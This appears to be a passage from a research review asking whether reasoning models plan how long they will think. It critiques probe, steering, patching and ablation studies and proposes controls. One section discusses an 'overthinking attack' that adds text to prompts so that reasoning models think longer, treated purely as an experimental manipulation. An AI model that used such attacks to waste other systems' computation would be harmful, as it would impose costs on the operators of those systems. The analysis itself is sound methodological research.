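Probes trained on natural language succeeded in 29 of 44 tests, and those trained on counting in 2 of 28. Merzouk and colleagues suggest that the counting tasks tie length to a single feature of the prompt, so the regression can use any direction correlated with that feature, even one unrelated to length in other tasks. Natural-language datasets contain many kinds of question, so the regression has to find something more general. A probe that depends on a surface cue can have a tiny error on the task it was trained on and still be useless on others. On Llama, the probe trained on counting down had an error of 4 tokens on its own task and 236 on MMLU-Pro, where always guessing the median gave an error of 172.

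Transfer also varied by target. Probes trained on other natural-language data beat the median in 2 of 6 tests on GSM8K and in 27 of 38 on all other targets. Some of the failures may be due to scale, since a probe that ranks positions correctly but predicts answers twice as long as they are will have a larger absolute error than the median. Answers in many datasets also end in similar ways, and a probe can learn to recognise the ending, which may explain some of the successes.

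The evidence for long-thinking models and predictions made before generation comes from Milios and Pal. When they trained the scout's probes on other datasets and tested them on MMLU-Pro, R² for the five candidates fell from 0.29–0.63 to 0.02–0.46. The router still saved as much as before, because routing depends on roughly which problems take many tokens, not on exact counts. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, whose formats resemble none of the training data, the transferred router cost slightly more than one using median lengths.

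Text predictors can also pass this kind of test. On MMLU-Pro, a transferred router that looked up similar questions by their sentence embeddings saved 18.1 per cent, while the scout's router saved 26.6 per cent.

Sheng and colleagues tested their predictor outside mathematics once. They chose 100 questions from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and made a second version of each using an attack designed to make reasoning models overthink. The predictor gave much higher lengths for the altered versions. But the attack changes the prompt, so a predictor that responded to the changed text could produce the same result. The test compares the predictions only with each other and includes no text-only predictor.

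### Runs that stop at the cap

The lengths a probe learns to predict may be distorted, because researchers limit how much a model can write. Sheng and colleagues stopped each run at 16,384 tokens. Merzouk and colleagues stopped at 1,024 and discarded the unfinished answers.

Suppose a model uses 10,000 tokens on a question in six of eight runs and 30,000 in the other two. The mean is 15,000. If the researcher records the two long runs as 16,384 tokens, the mean falls to 11,596, and if the researcher discards them, it falls to 10,000. Both methods make the reasoning on questions with occasional very long runs look shorter and more consistent in length than it is. This removes much of the variation that would support the view that the model settles the length during the reasoning.

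A cap can also make a probe look better. Imagine that 97 per cent of questions take 3,000 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 2,000, and that the model gets stuck on the remaining 3 per cent and hits the cap of 16,384 every time. Those few questions would account for 57 per cent of the variance in length. A probe that could only detect those questions would reach a correlation of 0.76 with length. It would be predicting which questions the model fails to finish, and its score would not be evidence that the model planned to think for 16,384 tokens.

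Sheng and colleagues don't say how many of their MATH runs reached the cap. Average lengths of 3,000 to 4,300 tokens on MATH-500 suggest that most did not, but the example shows that a small share can matter. On another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, they noticed that their smallest model's overlong responses were sometimes cut off. Using the median of the eight runs would help, because the cap doesn't change the median as long as no more than three runs reach it.

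Discarding unfinished answers matters more when there are many of them. For Llama-3.1-8B, Merzouk and colleagues removed roughly a third of the answers on OpenThoughts-1k. Questions that tend to produce the longest answers either drop out or keep only their shortest answers. The remaining lengths are closer together, which also improves the median baseline, so it is hard to say whether the filter makes the probe look better or worse. On MMLU-Pro, the filter removed 4.8 per cent of the training answers but 14 per cent of the test answers. The training questions were the first 10,000 in the file and the test questions were the last 2,256, and the difference in removal rates suggests that the two groups are not alike.

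Milios and Pal's data has a milder version of the problem, because they kept only problems to which every candidate gave a valid answer.

### Which controls cover long-thinking models

No published set of probes combines a reasoning model's own activations with controls for the text. The table shows the work of Sheng and colleagues in the first column, Milios and Pal in the second, and Merzouk and colleagues in the third.

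| Control | Reasoning models, own activations | Reasoning models, scout's activations | Ordinary models, own activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only predictor | none | nine datasets | GSM8K |
| Regression that includes difficulty | none | nine datasets | none |
| Correlation at equal difficulty | none | LiveCodeBench, easiest problems | none |
| Shuffled labels | none | none | GSM8K, during the answer |
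| New datasets | AlpacaEval, predictions only | seven datasets | up to seven datasets, during the answer |

The first column matters most for the planning view. Filling much of it would need no new runs, because Sheng and colleagues already had the text, difficulty level, activations and eight thinking lengths for every MATH question.

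## Different thinking lengths for the same question

Comparing different questions, even with controls for wording and difficulty, can't fully separate a length plan from a description of the problem, because the two would vary between questions in much the same way. A more direct test keeps the question the same and changes how long the model thinks about it. The signal at the last prompt token should then change with the thinking length if it is a plan, and stay the same if it only describes the problem.

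The easiest way to get different thinking lengths for one question is to run the model on it several times. Repeated runs show how accurately length could at best be predicted from the prompt alone, but they can't reveal a plan.

### The most a prompt can predict

Let L be the thinking length and x the prompt. Across a dataset, the variance of L splits into two parts:

Var(L) = Var(E[L | x]) + E[Var(L | x)]

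E[L | x] is the average length over many runs of prompt x, so the first part is the between-question variance. The second part is the within-question variance, averaged over all questions.

If a predictor uses only the prompt, its correlation with the thinking lengths of single runs equals its correlation with the questions' average lengths, multiplied by the square root of the share of variance that lies between questions. That square root is the highest correlation with single runs it can reach, even if it predicts every question's average exactly.

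Suppose 75 per cent of the variance in thinking length lies between questions. The highest correlation that a prediction from the question alone can reach with single runs is then √0.75, or 0.87. Averaging eight runs per question cuts the within-question part of the variance from 25 to about 3.1, which raises this ceiling to √(75/78.1), or 0.98. Sheng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.84. With this split, their probe would have captured about 94 per cent of the variance in the question averages if it predicted single runs, and about 73 per cent if it predicted means of eight.

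Merzouk and colleagues measured a spread of 34.8 tokens in the length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the same GSM8K question. This figure is slightly too high because they compared each answer with the median of only nine others, which is itself uncertain. Using the median of all ten gives a spread of 30.0 tokens, which is slightly too low because each answer helps set the median. The probe's error of 42.3 tokens was 1.22 to 1.41 times the spread, so much of the error came from differences between runs that can't be predicted from the prompt alone.

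These are absolute errors, not shares of variance. If lengths were normally distributed, comparing the spread with the median baseline's error of 58.7 tokens would imply that differences between questions account for 65 to 74 per cent of the variance. The highest possible correlation with the length of a single run would then be 0.81 to 0.86, and the probe's error would correspond to a correlation of 0.69. This conversion is rough because real lengths have heavier tails than a normal distribution. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) found such tails in 100 responses to each of 1,000 chat prompts.

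*Robust Length Prediction* ran each prompt 16 times on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The typical spread was between 11.5 and 18.2 per cent of a prompt's median length, depending on the model and task. On school mathematics with Qwen, its best predictor had an error of 30 tokens, slightly less than the run-to-run spread of 33. This is consistent with the limit that run-to-run variation puts on predicting a single run, because the study scored predictions against each prompt's median length over the 16 runs, so a perfect predictor would have an error of zero however much single runs varied.

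### Repeated runs of reasoning models

None of those models is a reasoning model. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) measured run-to-run variation in reasoning models on problems where the task is to find the most plausible explanation of some facts. At a temperature of 0.6, the standard deviation of log token counts across runs of the same problem averaged 0.20 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.28 for Qwen3-32B. If these are natural logarithms, runs typically differ from the usual length for that problem by 20 to 30 per cent.

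The variation depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. At a temperature of 2.0, which makes unlikely tokens much more common, the figure was 0.22 for R1 but 0.76 for Qwen3-32B. Temperature affects only how the software draws tokens, so the activations at the last prompt token were the same at both settings. If the software always chose the most likely token, every run on a question would be identical and the within-question variance would be zero.

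The ceiling also depends on how much the questions differ. Run-to-run variation of 30 per cent matters little when some problems take ten times as long as others. In *Scout Before You Route*, 92 to 96 per cent of the variance in each candidate's length on CodeContests lies between problems, so randomness between runs does not explain the low R² of the scout's probe there. The ceiling would be lower among questions of similar difficulty.

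Sheng and colleagues could calculate the ceiling for MATH from their eight runs per question, but they don't report it. *ExpThink* (2026) ran one of the models they probed, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 512 times on each problem, which would be enough to estimate a ceiling very precisely. It used the runs to study whether repeated attempts explore different solutions, by dividing the standard deviation of response length by the mean for each problem.

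*SEER* (2025) may help explain why runs of the same question differ in length. On an easy programming problem, failed attempts were more than twice as long as successful ones in three of the models that Sheng and colleagues probed.

| Model | Failed runs, mean tokens | Successful runs, mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2,037 | 850 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 2,406 | 793 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1,851 | 755 |

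On a harder problem, the gap was much smaller. The 7-billion-parameter model's failed runs had a median of 9,489 tokens and its successful runs a median of 8,296. Failed and successful runs of a problem start from the same activations at the last prompt token, so a plan stored there can't explain the difference. The difference fits the view that length depends on how the reasoning goes, but this is a case study of two problems. Length could also have caused some of the failures, if very long runs reached an output limit.

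Variation between runs is not evidence against a plan, though. A model might set a length in advance and follow it only loosely, and a model with no plan could produce the same spread. Every run has the same activations at the last prompt token, so there are no differences in activations to compare with the differences in length. To make the activations differ, a researcher has to change the prompt or the model.

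### Four ways to change the length

Suppose a researcher fits a probe to ordinary runs and then applies it, without refitting, to the same questions after one of four changes. The table shows what should happen to the probe's prediction under each view.

| Change | If the signal is a plan | If it describes the problem |
|---|---|---|
| A different effort setting | Rises or falls with thinking length | Stays the same |
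| A token budget in the prompt | Moves towards the budget, if the model obeys it | Stays the same |
| A paraphrase | Changes only if average thinking length changes | Stays the same, even if thinking length changes |
| Training that shortens reasoning | Falls with thinking length | Stays the same |

The first three changes alter the prompt's text, so a probe could detect the new words rather than a new plan. Training keeps the prompt the same but can alter every activation in the model.

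### Effort settings

No published study appears to have applied a single length probe to the same questions at different effort settings. Milios and Pal come closest. They forecast the thinking lengths of two models at two effort settings each, but fitted a separate probe for each setting.

The scout's activations for a question were the same at every effort setting, so the probes' weights and constants had to account for the different lengths. Accurate predictions from probes fitted separately to each setting don't show that the signal follows the setting. To test that, the researcher has to use the same fixed probe across settings.

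Fitting one probe to runs from both settings creates another problem. If the setting reaches the model as words in the prompt, the probe can learn to add a fixed number of tokens whenever it detects the words for high effort. It would then predict the average increase correctly without detecting a plan. A stricter test would be to check whether the probe also predicts which questions get much longer thinking at high effort and which get about the same.

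The effort setting also has to change thinking length, and it sometimes doesn't. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested two models and found almost no difference in thinking length between low and high effort on arithmetic problems. The difference was larger on logic and relational reasoning tasks, but still small compared with the differences between tasks. The paper suggests that the setting acts as an upper limit on the number of tokens, while training largely determines how the model divides its effort between questions. If so, changing the setting may leave any plan unchanged on questions where the model stops well below the limit.

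Effort has a much larger effect in Milios and Pal's data. At the same price per token, gpt-oss-120b cost 2.6 times as much per question at high effort as at medium effort on AIME and 6.2 times as much on APPS, with the other datasets in between. These datasets would therefore suit a probe experiment much better than simple arithmetic, where there may be no change in length for the probe to detect.

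### Length budgets

A budget is more precise than an effort setting because it gives the model a number to aim for. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) used reinforcement learning to train L1, a reasoning model that follows a thinking length stated in the prompt. Such a model should be useful for testing a probe because a researcher can ask it the same question with budgets of, say, 1,000 and 4,000 tokens. Sheng and colleagues cite L1 as an example of length control but don't probe it.

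*LARFT* probes models trained to follow length instructions, though they are not reasoning models and the instructions concern the length of the whole response in words. It compares three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the original, one trained with a reward for matching the requested length, and one that also learned to count the words in its own past responses. The probes used 100 Chinese and English prompts that asked for 128 to 512 words. For each layer, the researchers fitted one regression to the activations at the first generated token and another at the last, and tested both on held-out prompts.

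At the first generated token, the correlation between predicted and actual length was highest for the version with both kinds of training. The paper interprets this as better planning, but the correlation would also rise if the model followed the requested length more closely, because a probe that recovers only the requested length would then predict the actual length better.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. On *LARFT*'s main benchmark, responses missed the requested length by an average of 31 per cent for the original model, 17 per cent after training with the length reward, and 11 per cent after both kinds of training. Suppose that requests are spread evenly between 128 and 512 words, and that response lengths are normally distributed around the request with these same average misses. The predictions of a probe that recovered only the requested length would then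 correlate with the actual lengths at 0.67, 0.85 and 0.93 for the three versions of the model. Planning could therefore appear to improve without any change in what the activations contain.

Researchers could look for a plan beyond the requested length by testing whether the probe predicts how far the model misses that length. If a model asked for 300 words tends to write 380 on a certain topic, and plans to do so, the probe should predict 380 from the model's activations. With only 100 prompts, the misses would probably be too noisy for this test. A larger set could repeat each task with several requested lengths, so that the task and the requested length vary independently.

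At the last generated token, the probes already did well by the second layer. The response is complete at that point, so its length is the number of tokens already generated. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) also found strong length information in the second layer, where the attention output correlated closely with the number of tokens generated so far. A running count like this would help a model keep to a budget, but a model could have one without planning the length in advance. The same study reports that length-related units became more active when the prompt specified a length. As with effort settings, that change could reflect the words added to the prompt.

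*LARFT* also found that training models only to count the words in a text barely changed how well they followed length instructions, so knowledge of length shouldn't be mistaken for control over it. On a 100-point scale, Qwen2.5-3B went from 46.0 to 46.8 and Llama-3.2-3B from 40.9 to 40.7. However, models that had this training first gained an average of 3.9 points more from the length reward afterwards.

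### Overthinking attacks and paraphrases

Only one of Sheng and colleagues' experiments compares predictions for two versions of the same question. In that experiment, which used AlpacaEval, their probe predicted longer thinking after an overthinking attack. Kumar and colleagues developed the attack, which leaves the model's answers about as accurate as they are without it.

Both views predict this result. A model that plans its thinking length would plan to think longer when a prompt provokes more thinking. But the added text, besides being a surface cue, may also give the model something else to work out, which makes the whole prompt harder. A probe that detects demanding prompts would then give a higher prediction even if the model had no plan.

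The test would be more informative if it also measured how long the model actually thought about each version. The researchers could then check whether the questions with the largest predicted increases also had the largest actual increases. They could also add a third version of each question with harmless text of the same length. If the prediction rose just as much for the harmless text but thinking length stayed the same, the probe would be detecting the extra text rather than a plan.

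Paraphrasing a question changes its wording without adding material or changing the problem. If rewording changes the probe's prediction but not the average thinking length, the probe depends on surface cues. If neither changes, the result fits both planning and problem recognition. Paraphrases are informative when they change how long the model thinks, perhaps because one wording suggests a quicker method. If the model plans its thinking length, the probe should predict which wording leads to longer thinking.

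These differences may be small, so the test would need many runs. Suppose the standard deviation of log length between runs is 0.28, as it is for Qwen3-32B, and the true difference between two wordings has a standard deviation of 0.10 across questions. With eight runs of each wording, even a perfect predictor of the true differences would have a correlation of only 0.58 with the measured ones. With 32 runs of each, the correlation would be 0.82.

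### Training that shortens reasoning

Training can change how long a model thinks about the same prompt, and several methods already use it to shorten thinking and save computation. In *ExpThink*'s comparison on non-mathematical benchmarks, one such method, LC-R1, cut the output of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by 44 per cent and that of the 7-billion-parameter version by 36 per cent. Sheng and colleagues fitted probes to the original versions of both models. They could apply the same probes to the versions trained with LC-R1 and see whether the predicted lengths fall too.

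If the predictions stayed the same while the actual lengths fell, the probe would probably be detecting something about the problem rather than a planned length. This wouldn't quite rule out a plan, because training might make the model end its thinking earlier for any given plan, for example by raising the probability of the end-of-thinking token once the model has found an answer.

A fall in the predictions would also be ambiguous, because further training can shift activations for reasons unrelated to length. To control for this, one could train a second copy of the model for the same amount on the same questions, but without rewarding brevity. If the original probe's predictions fell for the model trained to be brief but not for this copy, the fall would be linked to the change in length. Refitting the probe wouldn't help, because its new weights would adjust to the shorter lengths, just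 as Milios and Pal's separate probes adjusted to different effort settings.

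## Whether the model uses the length signal

A signal could track thinking length through every change of prompt or training without influencing when the model stops. Sheng and colleagues tested for this influence by steering, and their claim that models use a length plan depends largely on the results.

### Difference-in-means vectors

Steering needs a direction to push in. A common way to find one is to average the activations over two groups of examples and subtract one average from the other. The result is a difference-in-means vector. Sheng and colleagues grouped MATH questions by difficulty level and used the activations at the last prompt token. In each layer, they calculated a vector for every level *i* from 2 to 5:

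rᵢ = (mean activation at level i) − (mean activation at level 1)

Sheng and colleagues compared the four vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the main models, the average similarity was above 0.9 throughout and rose with depth. In the layer where it was highest, the cosines were around 0.99. The vectors' magnitudes also grew with difficulty, roughly in proportion to how much more thinking each level took than level 1. They interpret this magnitude as the planned amount of thinking.

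The cosines are weaker evidence than they look, because all four vectors subtract the same mean. Suppose the five level means lay in unrelated directions from a common centre, each at distance *s*. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so

rᵢ · rⱼ ≈ s²  and  |rᵢ| ≈ |rⱼ| ≈ √2 s

and the cosine would be about s²/2s² = 0.5. Unrelated level means would therefore already give cosines near 0.5, not 0.

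The cosines could be 0.99 even if the levels didn't lie in order. If the level 1 mean were ten times as far from the centre as the others, its distance alone would produce cosines of 100/101, or about 0.99. But the four vectors would then have almost the same magnitude, so the growth in magnitude is better evidence than the cosines that harder levels lie further along a line. Comparing vectors with no mean in common, such as level 2 minus level 1 and level 4 minus level 3, would be a more direct check.

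It is also unclear what the line represents. The vectors are differences in means between hard and easy questions, not between long and short chains of thought. Hard questions may also differ from easy ones in wording and subject, and the vectors would include those differences too. One could get closer to length by comparing questions from the same level that led to long thinking with those that led to short thinking.

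### Steering along the vector

Sheng and colleagues averaged the four vectors into one vector, r, and added a multiple of it to the activations:

h′ = h + λr

They varied the steering strength λ from −0.2 to 0.2 and applied the steering in every layer and at every token position. On mathematics benchmarks, negative steering shortened the thinking and positive steering generally lengthened it, while the length of the final answer barely changed.

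The table shows average thinking lengths on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond and on code execution, where the model must work out what a program does when it runs.

| Model | Code, λ = −0.2 | Code, λ = 0 | Code, λ = 0.2 | GPQA, λ = −0.2 | GPQA, λ = 0 | GPQA, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1,972 | 4,682 | 10,482 | 959 | 7,428 | 7,785 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 281 | 1,626 | 4,688 | 1,022 | 6,998 | 8,380 |
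| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 347 | 1,428 | 2,198 | 886 | 6,366 | 5,137 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 231 | 1,202 | 3,466 | 266 | 5,881 | 7,274 |
| QwQ-32B | 1,054 | 1,682 | 2,927 | 6,490 | 8,088 | 9,863 |

The vector was derived from mathematics questions but also affected thinking length on programming and science questions, which suggests it is not specific to mathematics. On code execution, the 7-billion-parameter model normally thought for 1,626 tokens. Steering with the vector cut this to 281 or raised it to 4,688.

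The 14-billion-parameter model is an exception. Positive steering shortened its thinking from 6,366 tokens to 5,137 on GPQA, and from 7,299 to 6,494 on a coding test. If the vector's magnitude encoded a planned length, adding more of the vector shouldn't make the model stop earlier.

Strong negative steering also seems to have done more than shorten the thinking. At λ = −0.2, the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill models scored 6, 15 and 17 per cent on GPQA, below the 25 per cent or so expected from guessing among four options. Many of the steered runs probably produced no usable answer. Moderate positive steering raised accuracy by 0 to 5.8 percentage points across three mathematics benchmarks, which suggests that some of the added thinking was useful.

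R1-Distill-Llama-8B was more sensitive to steering, so Sheng and colleagues steered it at a tenth of the strength. Its average thinking length on MATH-500 was 3,042 tokens at the most negative steering strength, 3,457 without steering, and 3,654 at the most positive strength.

They also tried to connect the vector to their probe by putting it into the probe's formula:

w·r + b

The result was positive in most cases, which they count as further evidence that the vector controls length. But r is the difference between two activations, and the constant *b* cancels when we subtract one prediction from the other, so the predicted change in length is w·r alone. If *b* were 3,000 and w·r were −500, the formula would still give +2,500, even though the vector lowers the predicted length.

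Dropping *b* would correct the calculation, but the result still wouldn't be independent evidence. The product w·r equals the mean of the probe's average predictions for levels 2 to 5, minus its average prediction for level 1, so it is positive for any probe that predicts longer thinking for harder questions.

### The end-of-thinking token

A token's logit is its score before conversion into a probability. Adding *c* to a token's logit multiplies its odds by eᶜ. Sheng and colleagues found that negative steering raised the logit of the end-of-thinking token and positive steering lowered it. The shift was much larger than for randomly selected tokens or for the token that ends the whole response.

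The shift in the end-of-thinking token's probability is a plausible route from the vector to thinking length, but almost any method of lengthening thinking would cause a similar shift. Each completed chain of thought contains one such token, so a model that thinks for twice as long must give it a lower average probability per step. The shift shows how steering changes length, but it doesn't show that the model had planned the length.

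Sheng and colleagues also tested whether changing this logit alone would have the same effect as steering. They multiplied it by a factor γ at each step and measured thinking length on MATH-500.

| Model | γ = 2 | γ = 1 (unchanged) | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4,446 | 4,317 | 16,159 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,013 | 3,393 | 11,309 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 3,267 | 3,149 | 15,914 |
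| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 3,038 | 3,029 | 6,963 |
| QwQ-32B | 3,624 | 3,690 | 16,256 |

With γ at 0.8, the models gave almost no correct answers, and three of them ran close to the 16,384-token cap. Doubling the logit had little effect on four models. The 7-billion-parameter model ended its thinking early but then wrote answers of 5,795 tokens instead of 386, perhaps because it kept reasoning in the answer. Its accuracy fell from 92 to 56 per cent.

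Because multiplying the logit was so much cruder than steering, Sheng and colleagues conclude that the logit shifts are "the result of planning, rather than the cause of planning". The test can't support that conclusion, because multiplying a logit changes it very differently from steering. A factor of 0.8 lowers a logit of 20 by 4, which divides the token's odds by about 55, but it raises a logit of −5 by 1, which nearly triples the odds. The same factor can therefore make stopping less likely at one step and more likely at another.

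A fairer comparison would shift the logit at every step by the same amount that steering does. If thinking length then changed as it does under steering, the logit shift would account for the whole effect. If it didn't, steering must also work by changing what the model writes along the way. Neither result would show whether the model plans without steering.

There is some evidence that steering changes what the model writes. The only large change is for "Alright", a common way to open a chain of thought, which falls by 0.20 under strong negative steering. Sheng and colleagues also report that positive steering favours words typical of long reasoning, such as "Hmm" and "Wait", but the changes for "Wait" are less than one ten-millionth, which is negligible whether the figures are logits or probabilities.

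In one of their examples, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B has to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100. Without steering, it opens with "Okay, so I have this problem", tries several methods and takes 2,253 tokens. With steering, it opens with "First, I observe that" and solves the problem in a few sentences. Steering may have moved the model into a more concise style, which shortened its chain of thought. In another example, though, QwQ-32B starts with much the same words with and without steering, and still writes less when steered.

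*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that a response's opening words can account for much of a steering vector's effect. The study trained vectors to improve reasoning, and the one for the last layer worked mainly by making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. Starting the response with those words, without the vector, gave about three quarters of the accuracy gain. Sheng and colleagues could check for a similar effect by giving steered and unsteered runs the same first sentence.

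### Controlling length without a plan

Steering can change how long a model thinks even if the model has no plan. In the toy model that has a 10 per cent chance of finishing at each step, halving that chance doubles the average from 10 steps to 20, although the model stores no length. A researcher can therefore control length by steering along a direction that affects the chance of stopping, even if the model never used that direction to set a length beforehand.

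Sheng and colleagues took their vector from activations before the first written token, but they also applied it at every token the model wrote. The whole effect could therefore have come from steering during the reasoning. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues note in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) that the effects of such steering can also build up. Adding the vector in one layer changes activations in the layers above and at later tokens, where the vector is then added again. Even a small λ may move activations much further than the differences between questions normally do.

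Directions computed from activations during the written reasoning give similar control over its length. In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) compared chains of thought on school mathematics that were over 1,000 tokens long with those under 100. They averaged the activations over every token of the reasoning and subtracted the short average from the long one. Adding a small multiple of this vector in all layers lengthened the thinking of three R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and subtracting it shortened their thinking. On school mathematics, the longer thinking raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 10 per cent but lowered the smallest model's by about as much.

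Sheng and colleagues cite this work and a similar method, SEAL, and claim to go further because their direction is already present when the model has read only the question. That shows when the information becomes available, but not when the model uses it.

Merzouk and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B, a non-reasoning model, along the direction of the probe that predicts, throughout an answer, the remaining length. They tested three layers on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. At layer 24, answers averaged 155 tokens at a steering strength of −8, 227 without steering and 283 at +8. At layer 8, however, a strength of +4 shortened answers. At layer 16, 67 per cent of answers reached the 1,024-token cap at +4, compared with 0.5 per cent without steering.

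They chose layer 24 and the range from −8 to +8 after seeing the results, and they didn't check whether the steered answers were correct. They also didn't establish whether the model uses the direction when it isn't being steered.

Steering can make a model's output longer without adding useful reasoning. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) steered models towards or away from a region of activation space associated with finishing. Moderate steering changed the length smoothly and had little effect on accuracy. With stronger steering, the added length no longer reflected meaningful computation, and the models increasingly got caught in loops. Steering studies therefore need to report repetition and accuracy as well as token counts.

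To show that a length direction is special, researchers also need to compare it with random directions of the same magnitude. Neither Sheng and colleagues nor Merzouk and colleagues report such a comparison for length. Gjølbye and colleagues did test random directions, but they had first removed the part that varied with length, so their test can't replace this comparison.

The comparison matters because steering a model along a direction unrelated to length can also make it think longer. *Therefore I am. I Think* steered two models towards or away from calling a tool, and grouped the results by model, benchmark, steering direction and whether the decision changed. The average chain of thought grew by at least 16 per cent in 12 of the 16 groups and stayed within 5 per cent of its original length in the other four. Reasoning often got longer whichever way the researchers steered, perhaps because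 the models had to reconcile the steering with the prompt. As a control, the researchers steered with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task. This changed none of the decisions, but they don't report how it affected length.

A useful length direction should at least lengthen thinking when pushed one way and shorten it when pushed the other. Sheng and colleagues' vector usually does this, so its effect is probably not just a general disturbance. This control is enough for some practical purposes, whether or not the models plan. Sheng and colleagues used negative steering to save tokens on easy mathematics and general knowledge questions while keeping accuracy about the same.

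### Patching and removing the signal

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on a donor prompt and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on a different prompt, overwriting the activations at a chosen layer and position with the saved ones. If the output becomes more like the donor's, the patched activations must have carried information that affects the output.

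Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used patching to test whether language models writing rhymes rely on information that a probe can decode. Each model read the first line of a couplet and wrote the second. In the largest models of three families, a linear probe could predict the rhyming word well at the line break, the last token before the model starts writing.

Ma and Rui call such information "planning-compatible". They reserve "causally active planning site" for a position where patching in activations from a different rhyme changes the rhyme the model writes. The table shows how often the second line used the donor's rhyme after they patched one position in all layers at once.

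| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the rhyme information at the line break. The other two models used the rhyming word itself, and the copy of the information that could be decoded at the line break had almost no effect. The result comes from five pairs of prompts, with 20 continuations each. As a control, Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the last word with zeros or with activations from an unrelated sentence, which rarely produced the donor's rhyme.

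Thinking-length probes usually read the same kind of position, so they too could be reading a copy of the length signal that the model never uses. Conversely, if patching the last prompt token did not change thinking length, a plan could still exist at other positions in the prompt. A test has to cover every token of the question, because every later token can attend to all of them.

But replacing every prompt activation in every layer would amount to giving the model the donor's question. It would then solve that question and think for as long as it requires. To avoid this, a researcher can change the activations only along the supposed length direction. If *u* is that direction, scaled to a magnitude of 1, then h·u is how far an activation lies along it. The patch is

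h′ = h + (h_donor·u − h·u) u

This gives the activation the donor's value along *u* and leaves everything at right angles to *u* unchanged. Suppose an easy question has a value of 3 and a hard one has a value of 9. Patching raises the easy question's value to 9, while the rest of each activation still comes from the easy question. If the model uses the signal, it should then think longer about the easy question.

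Ablation removes the signal instead of replacing it. Setting h·u to zero is risky, because zero may be an unusual value that the model treats as a very short or very long expected length. A safer choice is the average value over many questions, *m*:

h′ = h + (m − h·u) u

If the model uses the signal, ablating it should make the model think longer about questions it normally finishes quickly and less about questions that normally take long. If it doesn't, thinking length should stay about the same. Later layers can rebuild the signal from information the ablation leaves in place, so the ablation has to apply in every layer. Refitting the probe afterward would show whether a linear formula can still recover the length.

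Ma and Rui point out that patching in a representation may affect the output even if the model would not have used that representation in an ordinary run. Ablation also avoids this problem because it removes something that was there naturally, so if the output changes, the model was relying on it.

The closest published result to an ablation of this kind comes from Sun and colleagues, who edited attention heads, the components in each transformer layer that gather information from earlier tokens in parallel. In their R1-Distill models, they took the roughly 2 per cent of heads that contributed most strongly to the direction of short reasoning and edited the weights so that these heads no longer added anything along that direction. This changed 0.1 per cent of the model's parameters. The edited models produced fewer overly short chains of thought, and accuracy on short ones rose by 5.4 per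 cent.

Editing the heads is better evidence than steering that the models use the length signal, because it removes something the models normally do. But the edited heads act on every token, including those written during the reasoning, and the direction comes from finished chains of thought. The models may therefore have relied on a tendency to write briefly at each step rather than a length set before the first token.

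### Changes confined to the prompt

To test for a plan, a researcher has to change the signal only at prompt positions and then let the model reason without further interference. Nobody seems to have tested a reasoning model's length signal this way, but two studies of other behaviours show that the method is practical.

Belitsky and colleagues changed what a model stores about the prompt. For every earlier position, each layer stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values. The keys help determine how much later tokens attend to that position, and the values supply the information those tokens take from it. The researchers added a vector to the stored keys and values once, at the end of the prompt. The model doesn't recompute past positions, so a change in one layer doesn't build up in the layers above.

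The vectors came from comparing prompts whose examples showed worked reasoning with prompts whose examples gave only answers. Applying a vector once, at the end of the prompt, made small models reason more explicitly and in more steps. When the models chose the most likely token at each step, the vector raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, in all six models tested. On GSM8K, it raised accuracy in four models and lowered it in two. A single change at the end of the prompt can therefore influence many tokens of output. But the models had at most 8 billion parameters and weren't reasoning models, and the vector represented a way of answering rather than a length.

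*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) patched all aligned prompt positions between runs with thinking switched on and off, one layer and component at a time. It measured whether the response still met an instruction, such as a formatting requirement. Patching the prompt restored the original result less often for instructions that need planning than for those that need precision. The study takes this as a sign that some of the benefit for planning arises during the chain of thought. The same approach could show how much of the difference in thinking length between two runs is already present in the prompt activations.

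A patch should have an effect only where the theory predicts one. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) set this requirement before running its test, which patched in activations from prompts that state a constraint explicitly. A patch succeeded if it shifted the log-probability gap between the correct answer and a tempting shortcut by more than 1 where the constraint applied, and by no more than 1 where the researchers had removed it. A comparable standard for thinking length would require patches along the length direction to have a clear effect and equally large patches along random directions to have almost none.

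Sheng and colleagues could first run a simpler test with their existing vectors, steering only at prompt positions in some runs and only at generated tokens in others. If prompt-only steering had no effect, their published results would be due to steering during the reasoning. If it changed thinking length, the model would be able to use the direction later, but ablation would still be needed to show that it normally does. The direction might also represent difficulty instead of length, since a model that treats a question as harder could check its work more often without planning a length.

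## An experiment that would separate the three views

No published study combines these tests on one reasoning model. A small group could run the study proposed below. They would measure how predictable thinking length is, test whether the model's activations improve the prediction, and then change the supposed plan while keeping the question the same.

### A model with an effort setting

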